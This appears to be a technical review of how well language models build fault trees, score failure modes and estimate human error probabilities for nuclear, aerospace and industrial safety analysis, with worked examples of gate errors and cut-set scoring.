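The researchers also asked the chatbot to review the faulty tree. It kept approving the tree until they added the word "any" to the description of the system. To an engineer, "two of three" and "any two of three" mean the same thing here. Someone who thinks of adding "any" probably already suspects that a pair is missing, and so has more or less found the error without the chatbot's help.

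This single episode doesn't show how often such reviews fail. The EDF researchers still thought that a specially trained AI could support human reviewers, but they left open how many of the errors it would have to find to be worth using, and how many false alarms reviewers could tolerate. They also asked how to judge the reviewed model after someone has fixed every error the AI detected. If the AI then reports no errors, there may be none left, or the remaining ones may be of a kind it doesn't detect.

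### The York trial

*Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (Clegg, Habli and McDermid, 2024) describes a longer trial at the University of York. The researchers used an OpenAI tool for customising chatbots with standing instructions to build a version of GPT-4 called FLAGPT. They instructed it to analyse every part of a system, list the events and gates, and then write code to draw the tree. The trees had no probabilities, and the drawings were meant to help people spot mistakes in the logic.

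FLAGPT worked from short written descriptions of four systems: a gas leak response, tank overfill protection, aircraft wheel brakes, and the air supply to an aircraft cabin. The researchers ran each description 15 to 20 times.

The cabin air supply caused the most trouble. It includes two air conditioning packs, and according to the description, "BOTH need to be working to maintain the cabin air". Losing either pack is enough to cause the failure, so the packs belong under an OR gate. FLAGPT always put them under an AND gate. The word "both" may have caused the error, because it does mean AND when describing what the system needs in order to work. If each pack had a failure probability of 0.01, the wrong gate would make the result about 200 times too low.

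FLAGPT correctly wrote that the system needed both packs, but it used the wrong gate for them in the fault tree. A reviewer who read the explanation and only glanced at the diagram would have missed the error. When asked to check its answer, FLAGPT fixed a similar gate error higher in the same tree, but it corrected the gate for the packs only after someone told it explicitly what to change. Clegg and colleagues then had GPT-4 write several variations of the description, and FLAGPT got every one wrong.

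Running the same description twice and comparing the trees would not have revealed this error. Rewording the description is a better test and exposed the missing pair in the EDF trial, but here the reworded descriptions led to the same mistake.

Other errors went in the opposite direction and made the systems look less safe than they are. The gas leak system has two detectors, and FLAGPT always put their failures under an OR gate, as if losing one detector meant losing detection altogether. The aircraft has normal brakes, alternate brakes and an emergency brake. FLAGPT seemed to treat the alternate brakes as the emergency backup, and it left out the real emergency brake unless someone prompted it further.

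Clegg (2024) makes the same distinction in *why was FLAGPT making errors and should we blame the underlying mode?*, a blog post about the tool: a wrong AND can make people believe in redundancy that doesn't exist, while a wrong OR can make a system look much less robust than its design. The wrong AND is more dangerous. But one tree can contain both errors, which partly cancel, so the top event probability may look reasonable.

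### Who corrected the tree

In one case, a tank can overfill if a relay, R2, stays energised, but FLAGPT's first draft usually didn't cover why that might happen. The researchers asked it to expand on this and then asked about a particular switch, but neither request changed the analysis. After several more attempts, they asked whether two specific events shouldn't be connected by an AND gate for R2 to fail, and FLAGPT produced a revised tree.

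To ask the question that worked, the researchers had to know which two events mattered and which gate should join them, so at least that part of the revised tree came from them. The revised tree also had new gaps. It left out a push button that the typical first draft had included, and it didn't develop the failure of a second relay. Clegg and colleagues call the result a poor analysis overall.

They say this kind of exchange was typical, and that a user should usually expect to make 5 to 10 attempts at correction. Even then, the tree might only be good enough for the user to finish by hand. The errors could also change when they repeated an analysis, so corrections from one run might not fit the next. Clegg says the tool sometimes worked nearly perfectly and at other times needed correcting at almost every step. In *continuing an exploration of Large Language Models’ ability to ‘explain’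 complex texts*, Clegg says the first attempt at the cabin air supply generally got most of the analysis wrong.

Another problem would have appeared only if someone had put the trees into a solver. In the corrected cabin air tree, the loss of compressed air from engine 1 appears twice, once under each of two air cycle machines, with a different label each time. The same is true of engine 2. A person can see that the two labels refer to one failure, but a solver would treat them as two independent events. If a failure with probability 0.01 disables both inputs of an AND gate, the gate's output should have a probability of at least 0.01. With two labels, that failure contributes only 0.01² = 1E-4.

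One problem Kim and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory mention is that language models name identical components inconsistently when they write fault trees directly from system descriptions. Their system keeps a database of standard names, equipment tags and synonyms, and the model has to match each component to an entry before anyone builds a tree.

Despite all this, the York researchers thought the tool was useful. Most users in their group preferred to save time and make some manual corrections rather than do the whole analysis and drawing themselves. Clegg estimates that a person could do better but would take three to seven times as long. These are the impressions of people who built the tool, and the paper includes no timed comparison to support them. They are plausible for users like these, who could tell at a glance that a gate was wrong. But Clegg and colleagues say it would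 be difficult to trust the analysis without prior knowledge of the system, and users without that knowledge would save the most time by trusting it.

### A valid diagram with the wrong logic

In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase*, Shetiya, Garikapati and Sohoni (2024) asked three chatbots for a fault tree of a lidar, the laser sensor that many self-driving cars use to map their surroundings. Gemini first gave links to existing research, then a generic explanation that did not mention lidar. ChatGPT produced an unreadable picture. Perplexity, an AI search service, did better, particularly once the researchers asked for code for PlantUML, a program that turns text into diagrams.

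The first PlantUML version used only OR gates to join 17 basic causes, including a damaged detector, a broken scanner motor and a failing power supply. The researchers then asked for a new version suited to highly automated driving in all weather. PlantUML couldn't display the code, so they pasted its error messages into the chat, and a diagram appeared after seven rounds.

The final tree has only six causes. The detector and the scanner are gone. Laser degradation and power supply problems are under an AND gate, and so are bad weather and sun glare. Taken literally, this means that a lidar without power keeps working as long as its laser is in good condition. Shetiya and colleagues nevertheless judged that the tree met their requirements and had appropriate gates. They also concluded that the model understands how to use AND and OR, but the tree is good evidence against that.

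The trial had no probabilities, but giving every cause a probability of 0.01 shows what happened to the logic. The first tree gives 1 − 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.157. The final tree has two single causes and two pairs, which gives:

1 − (1 − 0.01)² × (1 − 0.0001)² ≈ 0.020

So the sensor would appear almost eight times as reliable, although nobody had changed it. When the researchers then asked for more causes, the chatbot produced a diagram with 20 causes and no gates. It added a note that some failures require several conditions, but didn't specify which.

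The seven error messages were all about syntax, meaning whether PlantUML could read the code, and not about whether the tree described a lidar. The EDF researchers had made the same distinction for risk models in general. A program can fairly easily check that a fault tree follows the grammar of its file format, but they knew of no research on automatically checking its meaning, which in their view happens only through peer review and expert judgement. A user who sends error messages back to a chatbot until they stop therefore gets a tree that a program can read but that may still be wrong.

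### Why there is no error rate

None of these trials shows how often a chatbot gets a fault tree wrong. Clegg and colleagues chose not to measure this because they had few system descriptions and few experts to judge the results, and they expected that even a panel of judges would be making subjective comparisons. They also doubted that a count of errors would mean much. A wrong gate might be more or less serious than a missing event, and either could be trivial or disastrous depending on where it is in the tree.

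The number of runs can give a false impression here. Four systems at 15 to 20 runs each come to somewhere between 60 and 80 analyses. But the packs got the wrong gate every time, so all the runs on the cabin air supply amount to roughly one observation about that gate. For the question of how many systems a tool can handle, the sample size is closer to four. If a tool had got all four right, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would come from the same calculation as for a run of successful demands:

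(1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.53

Even a perfect score on the four systems would have been compatible with GPT-4 failing on about half of all systems. This estimate also assumes that the four were a random sample of the systems engineers care about, which they weren't. Three came from published sources, two from an introduction to fault tree analysis and one from an aviation safety standard. GPT-4 may have seen the worked solutions in training, in which case an unpublished design would be harder.

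Human help makes it difficult even to define an error rate. First drafts, trees revised after one general request to check them, and trees revised after eight specific corrections would all have different error rates, and the last rate would depend mostly on who made the corrections. In the lidar trial, the authors also accepted a tree with clearly wrong gates, so a success rate based on their judgement would have counted that tree as a success.

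The trials can establish that certain errors happen, since one example is enough to show this. Such an example gives a reviewer reason to check every gate near words like "both" and "any", and to check whether the tree has several names for the same failure.

### What newer models do

The EDF researchers added a note that later models answered the two-of-three problem correctly at the first attempt. This is progress, but the arrangement is standard and has only three short cut sets, so success on it is weak evidence that a model could handle a cooling system with shared power supplies and hundreds of components.

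More recent work uses language models to write much larger trees. *JFTA-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses fault trees to test how well chatbots can help people track down malfunctions. Experts wrote the trees for three scenarios, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then generated trees for the other 123, in fields from power generation to aerospace. For each tree, the model received the rules of the format and an example. The finished trees average 140 nodes, counting gates and repair instructions as well as failures, while FLAGPT's typical first draft for the tank had ten events.

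Human experts reviewed all the generated trees before they went into the collection. The finished set therefore shows that newer models can produce drafts on this scale that experts are willing to work from, but not how many mistakes the drafts had. In the study's best result, Gemini 2.5 Pro found all the faults in 53.76% of conversations with a simulated user who answered vaguely and sometimes took back earlier statements. The model was given a fault tree to use in these conversations, so the result doesn't measure how well it writes one.

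Shentu and Trapp (2026) give the model a smaller role in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, a paper from a 2025 workshop on AI safety engineering. They argue that a human analyst should still lead the analysis, and their model suggests additional causes for events in an existing tree. They apply the method to a system that keeps a car in its lane.

A clear advantage of this method is that, in a tree without NOT gates, adding a cause under an OR gate can never lower the top event probability. A bad suggestion there takes up some of the analyst's time and may make the system look less safe than it is, but it doesn't hide a danger. Under an AND gate, every additional input that isn't certain to occur lowers the probability, so the analyst would have to check those suggestions much more carefully. The method also can't be expected to find a wrong gate if it only proposes causes.

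*LLM-based method for constructing fault trees* (Valcamonico, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) also presents its method as support for analysts, partly because people bring their own biases to a fault tree. The paper tests the method on one artificial case, a liquid mixing subsystem in a chemical plant. None of these later studies reruns the four York systems on a newer model, so it is unclear how much of FLAGPT's trouble with "BOTH" was specific to GPT-4.

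The fixed conversion rules of Kim and colleagues would prevent that mistake, provided the model recorded that the function needs both packs. FLAGPT would probably have recorded this correctly, since its written analysis had the requirement right. But if a model wrongly records the packs as redundant, the rules will produce an AND gate.

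## Generated fault trees compared with expert fault trees

The York researchers had no agreed answers to check their chatbot's fault trees against. One way to provide a reference is to choose a system for which experts have already built a fault tree. The expert tree may also contain mistakes, but comparing the two shows where they differ, and an engineer can then find out which one is right.

### A Korean feedwater system

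Kim and Kim did this for the auxiliary feedwater system of an OPR1000, a South Korean reactor design. The system supplies water to the steam generators when the normal supply fails, so that the reactor can still lose heat. They gave their customised GPT the inputs listed earlier, from the piping diagram to the basic event probabilities, and a task description that specified the tree's scope and modelling conventions.

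The GPT has strict rules for the format of the file it writes, as well as the gate rules for series and parallel parts. Analysts normally draw a tree in the solver, AIMS-PSA, which writes the file itself, so the format can't be wrong. The GPT has to write the file from scratch, so its instructions require exactly four lines per event and forbid extra blank lines, and built-in checks look for errors that would stop the import.

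AIMS-PSA imported the file and calculated a top event probability of 1.450E-5, with 6,184 minimal cut sets. The expert tree and the generated trees in all 20 sessions gave the same two numbers.

This match is far better than anything in the early chatbot trials, and it is more convincing because both the total and the number of cut sets agree. The average cut set contributes about 1.450E-5 / 6,184, or 2.3E-9, which is usually too little to change a total rounded to four significant figures, but losing that cut set would change the count. A wrong gate or a missing pump would therefore nearly always change at least one of the two numbers. However, solvers usually discard cut sets below a cut-off probability, and an error that affects only those cut sets would change neither number. Kim and Kim don't report their cut-off.

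The match is evidence only about the tree's logic, because people supplied the basic event probabilities and the common cause groups, and AIMS-PSA did the arithmetic. If a pump's failure probability had been ten times too low, both trees would have given the same wrong answer.

The supplied data may also have made the logic easier to construct. The totals agree so closely that the two trees almost certainly have the same basic events with the same probabilities. If the data listed every failure of every individual component, the model already had all the basic events and mostly had to arrange them. It would have had to identify the pumps on the diagram if the data listed only types of failure, such as "motor-driven pump fails to start". Kim and Kim don't describe the list in enough detail to tell which it was, but they write that their rules didn't define all the components and failure relationships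 in advance, so the model did at least some of that work.

Reading the diagram and the description is also where a language model can add the most. Kim and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory note that researchers have already generated fault trees automatically from structured engineering models, in which the connections between components are explicit. Most plants, however, have only drawings and text. In slides from the same laboratory, *Generative AI Agentic Architecture for Nuclear Safety Analysis*, Yadav (2026) adds that the nuclear industry has thousands of old piping diagrams only as low-resolution scans, which current tools struggle to read. Kim and Kim acknowledge that their method depends strongly on its inputs, and that ambiguities in the description or gaps in the list of failure modes can carry over into the tree.

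### Wrong trees with the right total

A wrong tree can match both the total and the number of cut sets. Take Jahanian's safety function again, where sensors S1 and S2 and the logic solver L1 form one detection path, and sensor S3 and the relay R1 form the other. Suppose a model makes two mistakes:

- It puts S3 in the first path. On its own, this would lower the top event probability from 4.497E-5 to 4.294E-5.
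- It puts S2 in the second path. This brings the probability back to exactly 4.497E-5, because the sensors are identical.

The tree still has seven minimal cut sets, but three of them are wrong. The error would matter if the plant used the tree to decide whether it could keep running while S3 was out for repair. The wrong tree gives a failure probability of 9.2E-4 for that period, and the right one gives 2.35E-3, about 2.6 times as high.

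This kind of mix-up could happen in many places in a feedwater system with several similar trains. Kim and Kim report that the structure of their tree was consistent with the expert's, including how it organises the trains, which makes a swap less likely. But they show only an excerpt of the two trees and don't explain how they compared the rest.

Wrong gates can also nearly cancel. Jahanian's function works if at least one detection path works *and* at least one valve works. A model might copy its gates from that sentence, much as FLAGPT did with the cabin air packs. It would then put an AND gate at the top, an OR gate over the two detection paths and an OR gate over the two valves. All three are the opposite of what a fault tree needs. Even if the gates inside each path are right, the tree now shows a failure only when some detection component and some valve fail together:

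3.184E-3 × 1.306E-2 = 4.16E-5

The first number is the chance that any of the five detection components has failed, and the second is the chance that either valve has. The result is only 7.5% below the correct figure and in the same safety integrity level, so an engineer who expected about 4.5E-5 would see no reason to worry. But all ten of the tree's minimal cut sets are wrong. The two figures are close because of a coincidence in Jahanian's data, which nobody could detect from the total alone. In this case, counting the cut sets would reveal the problem.

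### Which systems the rules were built on

Kim and Kim don't state which system they used to develop their rules. They describe starting with simple rules for series and parallel parts and extending them to finer details. If they refined those details until the rules produced the correct feedwater tree, the match shows that the rules fit this system but is much weaker evidence that they would work for another.

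The 20 sessions don't help with this, because they were all attempts at the same tree. They do put an upper bound on how often the tool gives a different answer for the feedwater system. Solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.14, so 20 identical results are still compatible with a different result in about one session in seven.

Other systems would be a better test. Kim and Kim report in one sentence that they applied the same procedure to "multiple additional OPR1000 systems" and got results consistent with the expert trees. They don't name the systems, say how many there were, or give any probabilities or cut sets. A later conference abstract, Kim and Kim's *Fault Tree Automation Through a Constraint-Driven Large Language Model*, mentions several case studies and "expert-level accuracy", also without figures, and the conference didn't require an accompanying paper. The additional systems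 could be strong evidence if the rules were already final when the GPT was first applied to them. But they all belong to the same reactor design, so even then it would be unclear how well the rules work on another designer's drawings.

### Comparing the cut sets themselves

A direct comparison of the cut sets would catch the swapped sensors. Kim and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory propose such a comparison as the last stage of their method for generating fault trees. Their language model lists the functions, systems and components in a description, then links them. The resulting schema can also include human actions and dependencies that cut across its levels. Its failure modes come from a fixed list that the researchers drew from existing fault trees. An analyst reviews the schema in a web browser, where a chat assistant can trace where an item came from but can't change it. Conversion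 rules then turn the approved schema into a fault tree. For the comparison, the researchers standardise the event names in the generated and reference trees, use a solver to find each tree's minimal cut sets, and compare the two lists.

They compare cut sets because two trees can look different and mean the same thing. "A fails, and so does B or C" has a different shape from "A and B fail, or A and C fail", but both have the minimal cut sets {A, B} and {A, C}. The order of events within a cut set doesn't matter either. Three scores then summarise the comparison:

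- Precision = matching cut sets / all cut sets of the generated tree
- Recall = matching cut sets / all cut sets of the reference tree
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision means the generated tree contains failures that the expert tree doesn't, and low recall means it misses failures that the expert tree contains. The tree with the swapped sensors matches four cut sets out of seven, so all three scores are 4/7, or 0.57. The tree with the three wrong gates matches none and scores zero, even though its total is almost right.

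For cut sets without an exact match, the researchers look for the most similar one in the other tree, using the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = events in both cut sets / events in either cut set

The wrong cut set {S1, S2} and the correct {S1, S3} share one of their three distinct events, so their similarity is 1/3. The similarity doesn't change the scores, but it is meant to help an analyst find the error, which here is that the tree has S2 where S3 should be.

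Kim and colleagues report no test results. They leave the comparison with expert trees to future work, and Yadav's slides also list rigorous verification and validation of fault trees as remaining work. The method is therefore not yet evidence that generated trees are right.

The analyst reviews the schema before conversion, so a high score for the final tree would reflect the analyst's work as well as the model's. Scoring the unreviewed schema too would show how much the analyst had to fix. The reference trees also shouldn't be among those used to compile the list of failure modes, because the model would then start with part of the answer.

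Differences in the level of detail are harder to deal with. Suppose the expert tree splits each of Jahanian's valve failures in two, a stuck valve and a failed actuator, while the generated tree has one event per valve. The expert tree then has four valve pairs where the generated tree has one, which brings it to ten cut sets. The generated tree matches only the six from the detection side, so its recall is 0.6, even though both trees describe the same failures and give the same total probability. The Jaccard similarity doesn't help, because {V1, V2} shares no event with any of the four pairs and scores zero against each. Someone would first have to group the detailed events, and standard names alone aren't enough for that.

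### Why cut set scores need weights

Precision and recall count every cut set equally, but cut sets can differ greatly in probability. In Jahanian's function, the valve pair has a probability of 4.29E-5, and the pair of logic solver and relay has a probability of 2.69E-10, about 160,000 times smaller. A generated tree that misses only one of these pairs has a recall of 6/7, whichever pair it misses.

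Leaving out the logic solver and relay pair keeps the total at 4.497E-5, to four significant figures, but leaving out the valve pair removes 95% of it and makes the function look 22 times as safe as it is. Recall can even be lower for a less serious error. A tree that leaves out the relay altogether loses three cut sets and has much lower recall than the tree without the valve pair, although its total is practically correct.

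A simple remedy is to weight each cut set by its probability. Weighted recall is then the combined probability of the reference cut sets that also appear in the generated tree, divided by the combined probability of all the reference cut sets.

| Missing from the generated tree | Recall | Weighted recall | Top event probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic solver and relay pair | 0.86 | 0.99999 | 4.497E-5 |
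| Valve pair | 0.86 | 0.045 | 2.03E-6 |
| Every cut set with the relay | 0.57 | 0.99998 | 4.497E-5 |

Weighting the cut sets also makes precision more informative. If the generated tree mistakenly puts the valves under an OR gate, it has the cut sets {V1} and {V2} instead of {V1, V2}. Six of its eight cut sets are correct, so its unweighted precision is 0.75. But those six have a combined weight of only 2.03E-6 out of a total of 1.31E-2, so its weighted precision is about 0.00016.

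The problem gets worse in larger trees. In a tree with 6,184 cut sets, a recall of 99.9% would still leave about six missing, and six cut sets can account for most of the top event's probability.

Jaccard similarity also doesn't account for probability. A three-event cut set has a similarity of 0.75 to the same cut set with a fourth event added. If the fourth event has a probability of one in a thousand, the two cut sets differ in probability by a factor of a thousand.

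A drawback of weights is that they depend on the condition of the plant. The logic solver and relay pair is negligible as long as the relay is almost always available. If the relay is out for repair, a failed logic solver is enough to disable detection, and a tree without that pair gives a failure probability about 24% too low. Any errors in the basic event probabilities also affect the weights. Reporting both kinds of score is therefore worthwhile, as is recalculating the weighted score for each plant condition in which the tree will be used.

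### A test with errors to count

Kim and Kim found no differences in the feedwater case, so their result can't show what kind of mistake such a system tends to make. In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) had GPT-4o build a model of the low-pressure coolant injection system at Millstone Unit 1, a closed US nuclear reactor, and found differences between it and one that people had built by hand.

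Their tree describes what has to work, whereas a fault tree describes what has to fail. It starts with the system's goal and continues through functions and subfunctions to components and the conditions for each component's success. Redundant components therefore go under an OR gate, because one of them is enough, whereas in a fault tree they go under an AND gate. Confusing the two gates would do as much damage here as in a fault tree.

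GPT-4o built the model one layer at a time. For each layer, a search program found the ten most relevant passages in the documentation, and GPT-4o proposed new elements and the gates connecting them to the layer above. A program checked the format and identifiers before adding anything to the model. The documentation came from a 1983 reliability study of the plant, whose writers had probably already worked out much of what the system needs to function, so raw design documents might be harder to use.

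The goals, functions and subfunctions were correct in all five runs, but each run missed about one to three components. The gates connecting subfunctions to components were the weakest part, with 88.9% to 96.3% correct. Those percentages would fit one to three wrong gates out of 27 in each run. *LLM-Based Retrieval-Augmented Construction of Dynamic Master Logic Models for System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026), a shorter account of the work, explains that a correct gate requires understanding how the elements interact as well as finding them.

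One to three wrong gates can make a large difference, since a single wrong gate changed the result for Jahanian's valves by a factor of 290.

Marandi and colleagues do weight their errors, but by layer. Their integrity score is

100 × F × exp(−E / (N × S))

F is a weighted average of how completely and accurately the model recovers each layer, with recall counting more than precision. E is the sum of the structural errors, including missing elements, missing links and wrong gates. N is the number of elements and links in the reference model, and S sets how much structural errors lower the score. Mistakes near the top of the model get larger weights because they affect more of the structure below them.

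That makes sense for a tool that helps people trace faults, but it doesn't replace weighting by probability. Redundancy between two pumps, for example, appears in the lower layers and can determine the result. The score also can't be read directly as a percentage. For one set of five runs, changing S from 0.4 to 0.6 raised the average score from 86.5 to 90.7, with the models unchanged.

The runs also differed from one another, even though the researchers had set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero. Scores ranged from 88.2 to 92.8 when the model expanded one element at a time, and the average fell from 90.4 to 86.4 when it expanded 15 at once. Kim and Kim's 20 sessions may have agreed partly because their inputs were more tightly specified. Marandi and colleagues tested only one system and did not check whether their model gives the same success paths and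 diagnoses as the reference, which they leave to future work.

### A benchmark for finding faults

JFTA-Bench, the collection of fault trees by Wang and colleagues, is larger than any of these tests, but it measures how well a model uses a finished tree to find faults. It has 3,130 cases based on 126 trees. At each turn, the model can ask a simulated user whether a particular fault has occurred or propose a repair, and conversations average about 41 turns.

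Wang and colleagues tested five models on a sample of 372 cases. The top three were Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 200 cases (53.76%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 197 (52.96%) and GPT-5 with 187 (50.27%). These scores are so close that the order could easily be chance. Gemini solved 70% of the cases with one or two faults and 41% of those with at least five. All five models are now well behind the best available.

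The scores have little bearing on failure probabilities. The trees contain no probabilities, and the most common mistake, poor planning (such as repeating a question the user had already answered), would not affect a solver's calculation. Misreading the tree's structure is more relevant, and it accounted for 7% to 16% of errors, depending on the model.

A small side experiment may matter more for generated fault trees. The researchers did not get the correct paths from images of the trees, even in a simplified task, while text versions gave nearly perfect results. A piping diagram is a different kind of drawing, but a system like Kim and Kim's has to read one correctly before its gate rules can help.

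## Model estimates compared with human judgement

Kim and Kim left the basic event probabilities to people. Other researchers have studied numbers and ratings that the model itself produces. Most of these quantities have no known true value, so the researchers compared them with the opinions of human assessors.

Assessors can work out their own answers without seeing the model's, and researchers then measure the difference. Alternatively, assessors can read the model's answer and decide whether it is acceptable. The second method takes much less work, but the model's answer may influence the assessor's opinion.

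In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) collects evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated answer instead of looking for information oneself. In one randomised study of US clinicians, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice made no significant difference. In other medical trials, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6 to 11% of cases. Experts were less susceptible than novices but still affected. An engineer who reads that a crew will miss an alarm with probability 0.01 may therefore find that estimate reasonable, but might have found 0.001 just as reasonable.

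### How closely people agree with each other

A model's agreement with an assessor is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two assessors would agree. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), expert panels scored diagnoses, then a group of language models and a second set of human panels each rescored some of the cases. For the quality of the main diagnosis, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the original panels' scores, compared with 0.40 for the second human panels. The comparison is rough because the models rescored 300 cases and the people only 30, but without it a reader would probably have blamed the models for disagreement that is normal among doctors.

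A model can also disagree with people and be right. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions with known answers, put the same questions to nine people. Pairs of them agreed 55% of the time on average, and all nine were wrong on 12 questions. At least three quarters of the 29 language models tested answered 5 of those 12 correctly. Scoring the models against the panel's answers would have marked those correct answers wrong. The panel had limited specialist experience, so the result is weak evidence about experts, but it is a good reason to check who a study's assessors were.

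A model and an expert, like two models, can also agree because they share an error, for example if both learned from the same faulty handbook.

### Human error

Human reliability analysis estimates the chance that a person or crew fails at a task, such as diagnosing a leak in time. Yang, Kang and Kim (2026), in *Quantitative Assessment of Human Error Probabilities and PSF Multipliers for Railway*, describe the typical calculation. The analyst starts with a nominal probability for the type of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more or less likely:

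human error probability = nominal probability × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

Their own estimate of the probability that a train driver makes an error in diagnosis is 1.23E-2. Rating the workload as "poor" multiplies this by 14.45, to 0.18. Most of the work in such an analysis goes into judgements like this rating, and a language model can get them wrong even when its arithmetic is correct.

Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025), in *From Checklists to Chatbots*, tested how well Claude Opus 4.1 could do the qualitative work in IDHEAS-ECA, a method from the NRC. The analyst describes the scenario, defines the human failures that matter and breaks each action into tasks. For each task, the analyst considers five mental functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. The analyst also decides which of 20 influencing factors, such as time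 pressure or unclear information, are present. The method produces a probability only after these steps.

The accident was a steam generator tube rupture, in which water from the reactor leaks through a broken tube into the steam side of the plant. The crew has to find the affected steam generator, isolate it, and cool and depressurise the reactor to stop the leak. Hildebrandt and Arigi gave the model no plant data, so it wrote a simple and a complicated version of the accident from what it had learned in training, then analysed both. The scenarios were coherent, although two of the pressure settings may belong to different plant designs.

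Two experts in the method reviewed the analysis. At least one of them apparently helped create the method, since the acknowledgements thank J. Xing and J. Y. Chang, and the paper cites Xing and colleagues for it. The reviewers wrote their comments directly on the finished analysis, so they saw the model's answer first. Automation bias would tend to make such reviewers too lenient, so the faults they found are credible, but they may have missed others.

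The model skipped several required steps, including describing how the operation unfolds, the timeline and the task analysis. It also mixed in concepts from other methods. For example, it assessed "teamwork", whereas IDHEAS-ECA assesses coordination between teams, which this accident does not normally require. It rated some influencing factors as "positive", although in this method a factor either has no impact or makes things worse.

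Some of these are faults of vocabulary, but others would have changed a probability. The model listed six human failures, and the reviewers commented that four of them are normally parts of a single one, because the actions are iterative and affect each other. Suppose an analyst gave every listed failure a probability of 0.01. The single failure would contribute 0.01 to the fault tree, while four separate ones under an OR gate, treated as independent, would contribute

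1 − (1 − 0.01)⁴ = 0.039

which is almost four times as much.

The analysis also named "dominant failure modes", though nobody had calculated any probabilities. A reviewer asked what the phrase meant, since a failure mode is normally dominant if it contributes most to the total probability of failure. The model had written a conclusion typical of such reports without doing the calculation needed to justify it. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) lists "plausible but unreviewed quantification" among the predictable failures of unconstrained models, and proposes tying the models to a fixed sequence of steps.

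The trial stopped before Claude estimated any probabilities, so it can't show how accurate those estimates would have been. It also covered only one type of accident and one model, which several newer models have since surpassed. The model apparently had to rely on its memory of the method, and a newer one given the manual might well avoid the wrong terms and missing steps.

### Looking the probability up

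*KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) takes its probabilities from a data collection called IDHEAS-DATA instead of asking a language model for them. The NRC compiled IDHEAS-DATA through a large literature review of human performance in nuclear and other work.

The user enters a description of a case. Four separately instructed copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet analyse the task, its context, the mental activities involved and the time limits. The model then combines these analyses with examples and a text version of the data tables, and proposes five attributes of the case, including the type of mental failure and the main influencing factor. An expert accepts or changes the attributes. A database search then finds the matching entry and returns its base human error probability, which is the starting value before an analyst adjusts for other conditions.

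This has a clear advantage over a number that a model simply states, because a reviewer can look up the entry and see where it came from. But the choice of entry still matters enormously. These four entries concern a crew assessing a situation with the help of emergency procedures:

| Error | Without a prior bias | With a prior bias | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing critical data | 1.6E-3 | 2.5E-1 | 156 |
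| Stopping data collection too early | 3.5E-4 | 8.2E-3 | 23 |

If the model wrongly classifies the crew as having had no fixed expectation and the expert agrees, the database will return a probability that is 156 times too low.

Xiao and colleagues measured how often the model got the attributes right, and not how far the resulting probabilities were off. They counted an attribute as correct if the right answer was anywhere among the model's top five. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy in the largest group of cases, which concern how familiar the scenario is, ranged from 67% for secondary influencing factors to 95% for the task. The main influencing factor was right in 78% of cases. All five attributes together can't have been right more often than the worst of them, 67%, and if the errors were independent, the figure would be about 38%:

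0.777 × 0.888 × 0.946 × 0.872 × 0.666 ≈ 0.38

The four preparatory analyses did not clearly help with the main influencing factor in this group. Among the cases where they made a difference, 43% improved and 57% got worse.

Experts check the model's answers at two stages, and both times they see the answer before making their own judgement. During use, they review the attributes the model proposes. They also helped to make the test. Public case data are scarce, so Xiao and colleagues took tasks described in some of the publications behind the tables and had a language model match them to table entries. Domain experts then approved or corrected the matches. If an expert approved a plausible but wrong match, the test would have counted the same mistake as correct.

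The test cases also came from the publications behind the tables that the system searches. For a new task, the tables may not contain a suitable entry. The closest match might come from another industry, since the tables include error rates for pharmacists dispensing medicine and for railway staff starting a shift. All four entries in the table above carry the note "expert judgment". In those cases the system finds another expert's earlier estimate rather than data.

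### Failure ratings

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, became established in aerospace and defence in the 1950s and 1960s. Unlike a fault tree, an FMEA usually starts with the components and works up. The analyst lists the ways in which each part can fail, then the causes and effects of each failure. Each failure receives three scores from 1 to 10:

- Severity (S): how bad the effect is.
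- Occurrence (O): how often the failure is likely to happen.
- Detection (D): how hard the failure is to notice in time, with 10 the hardest.

The product S × O × D, called the risk priority number, runs from 1 to 1,000. Engineers use it to decide which failures to deal with first.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams had ChatGPT 3.5 write such tables in November 2023 for six consumer products, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. They used industry associations to recruit safety professionals with at least two years' experience. Thirteen responded and gave 24 assessments, none of them for the sixth product, bath toys.

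The respondents liked the lists of failures much better than the numbers. They rated the completeness of the lists as good or better in 79% of assessments, but rated the severity scores as poor or fair in 54%, the occurrence scores in 70% and the detection scores in 65%. One wrote that the numbers seemed "too severe and too common" and that it was unclear what data they were based on. Another objected that ChatGPT had given different severity scores to strangulation hazards that should all have had the same score. The numbers could also change when the researchers repeated a prompt, and rewording the prompts didn't fix the main weaknesses.

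These assessors saw the model's table and knew that it came from ChatGPT. They might have been more lenient because the scores were already there, or harsher because they distrusted the source. They also disagreed with each other, giving the severity scores five ratings of "poor" and two of "excellent". Above all, they rated the quality of the scores without supplying their own, so "poor" might mean that a score was off by one point or by six.

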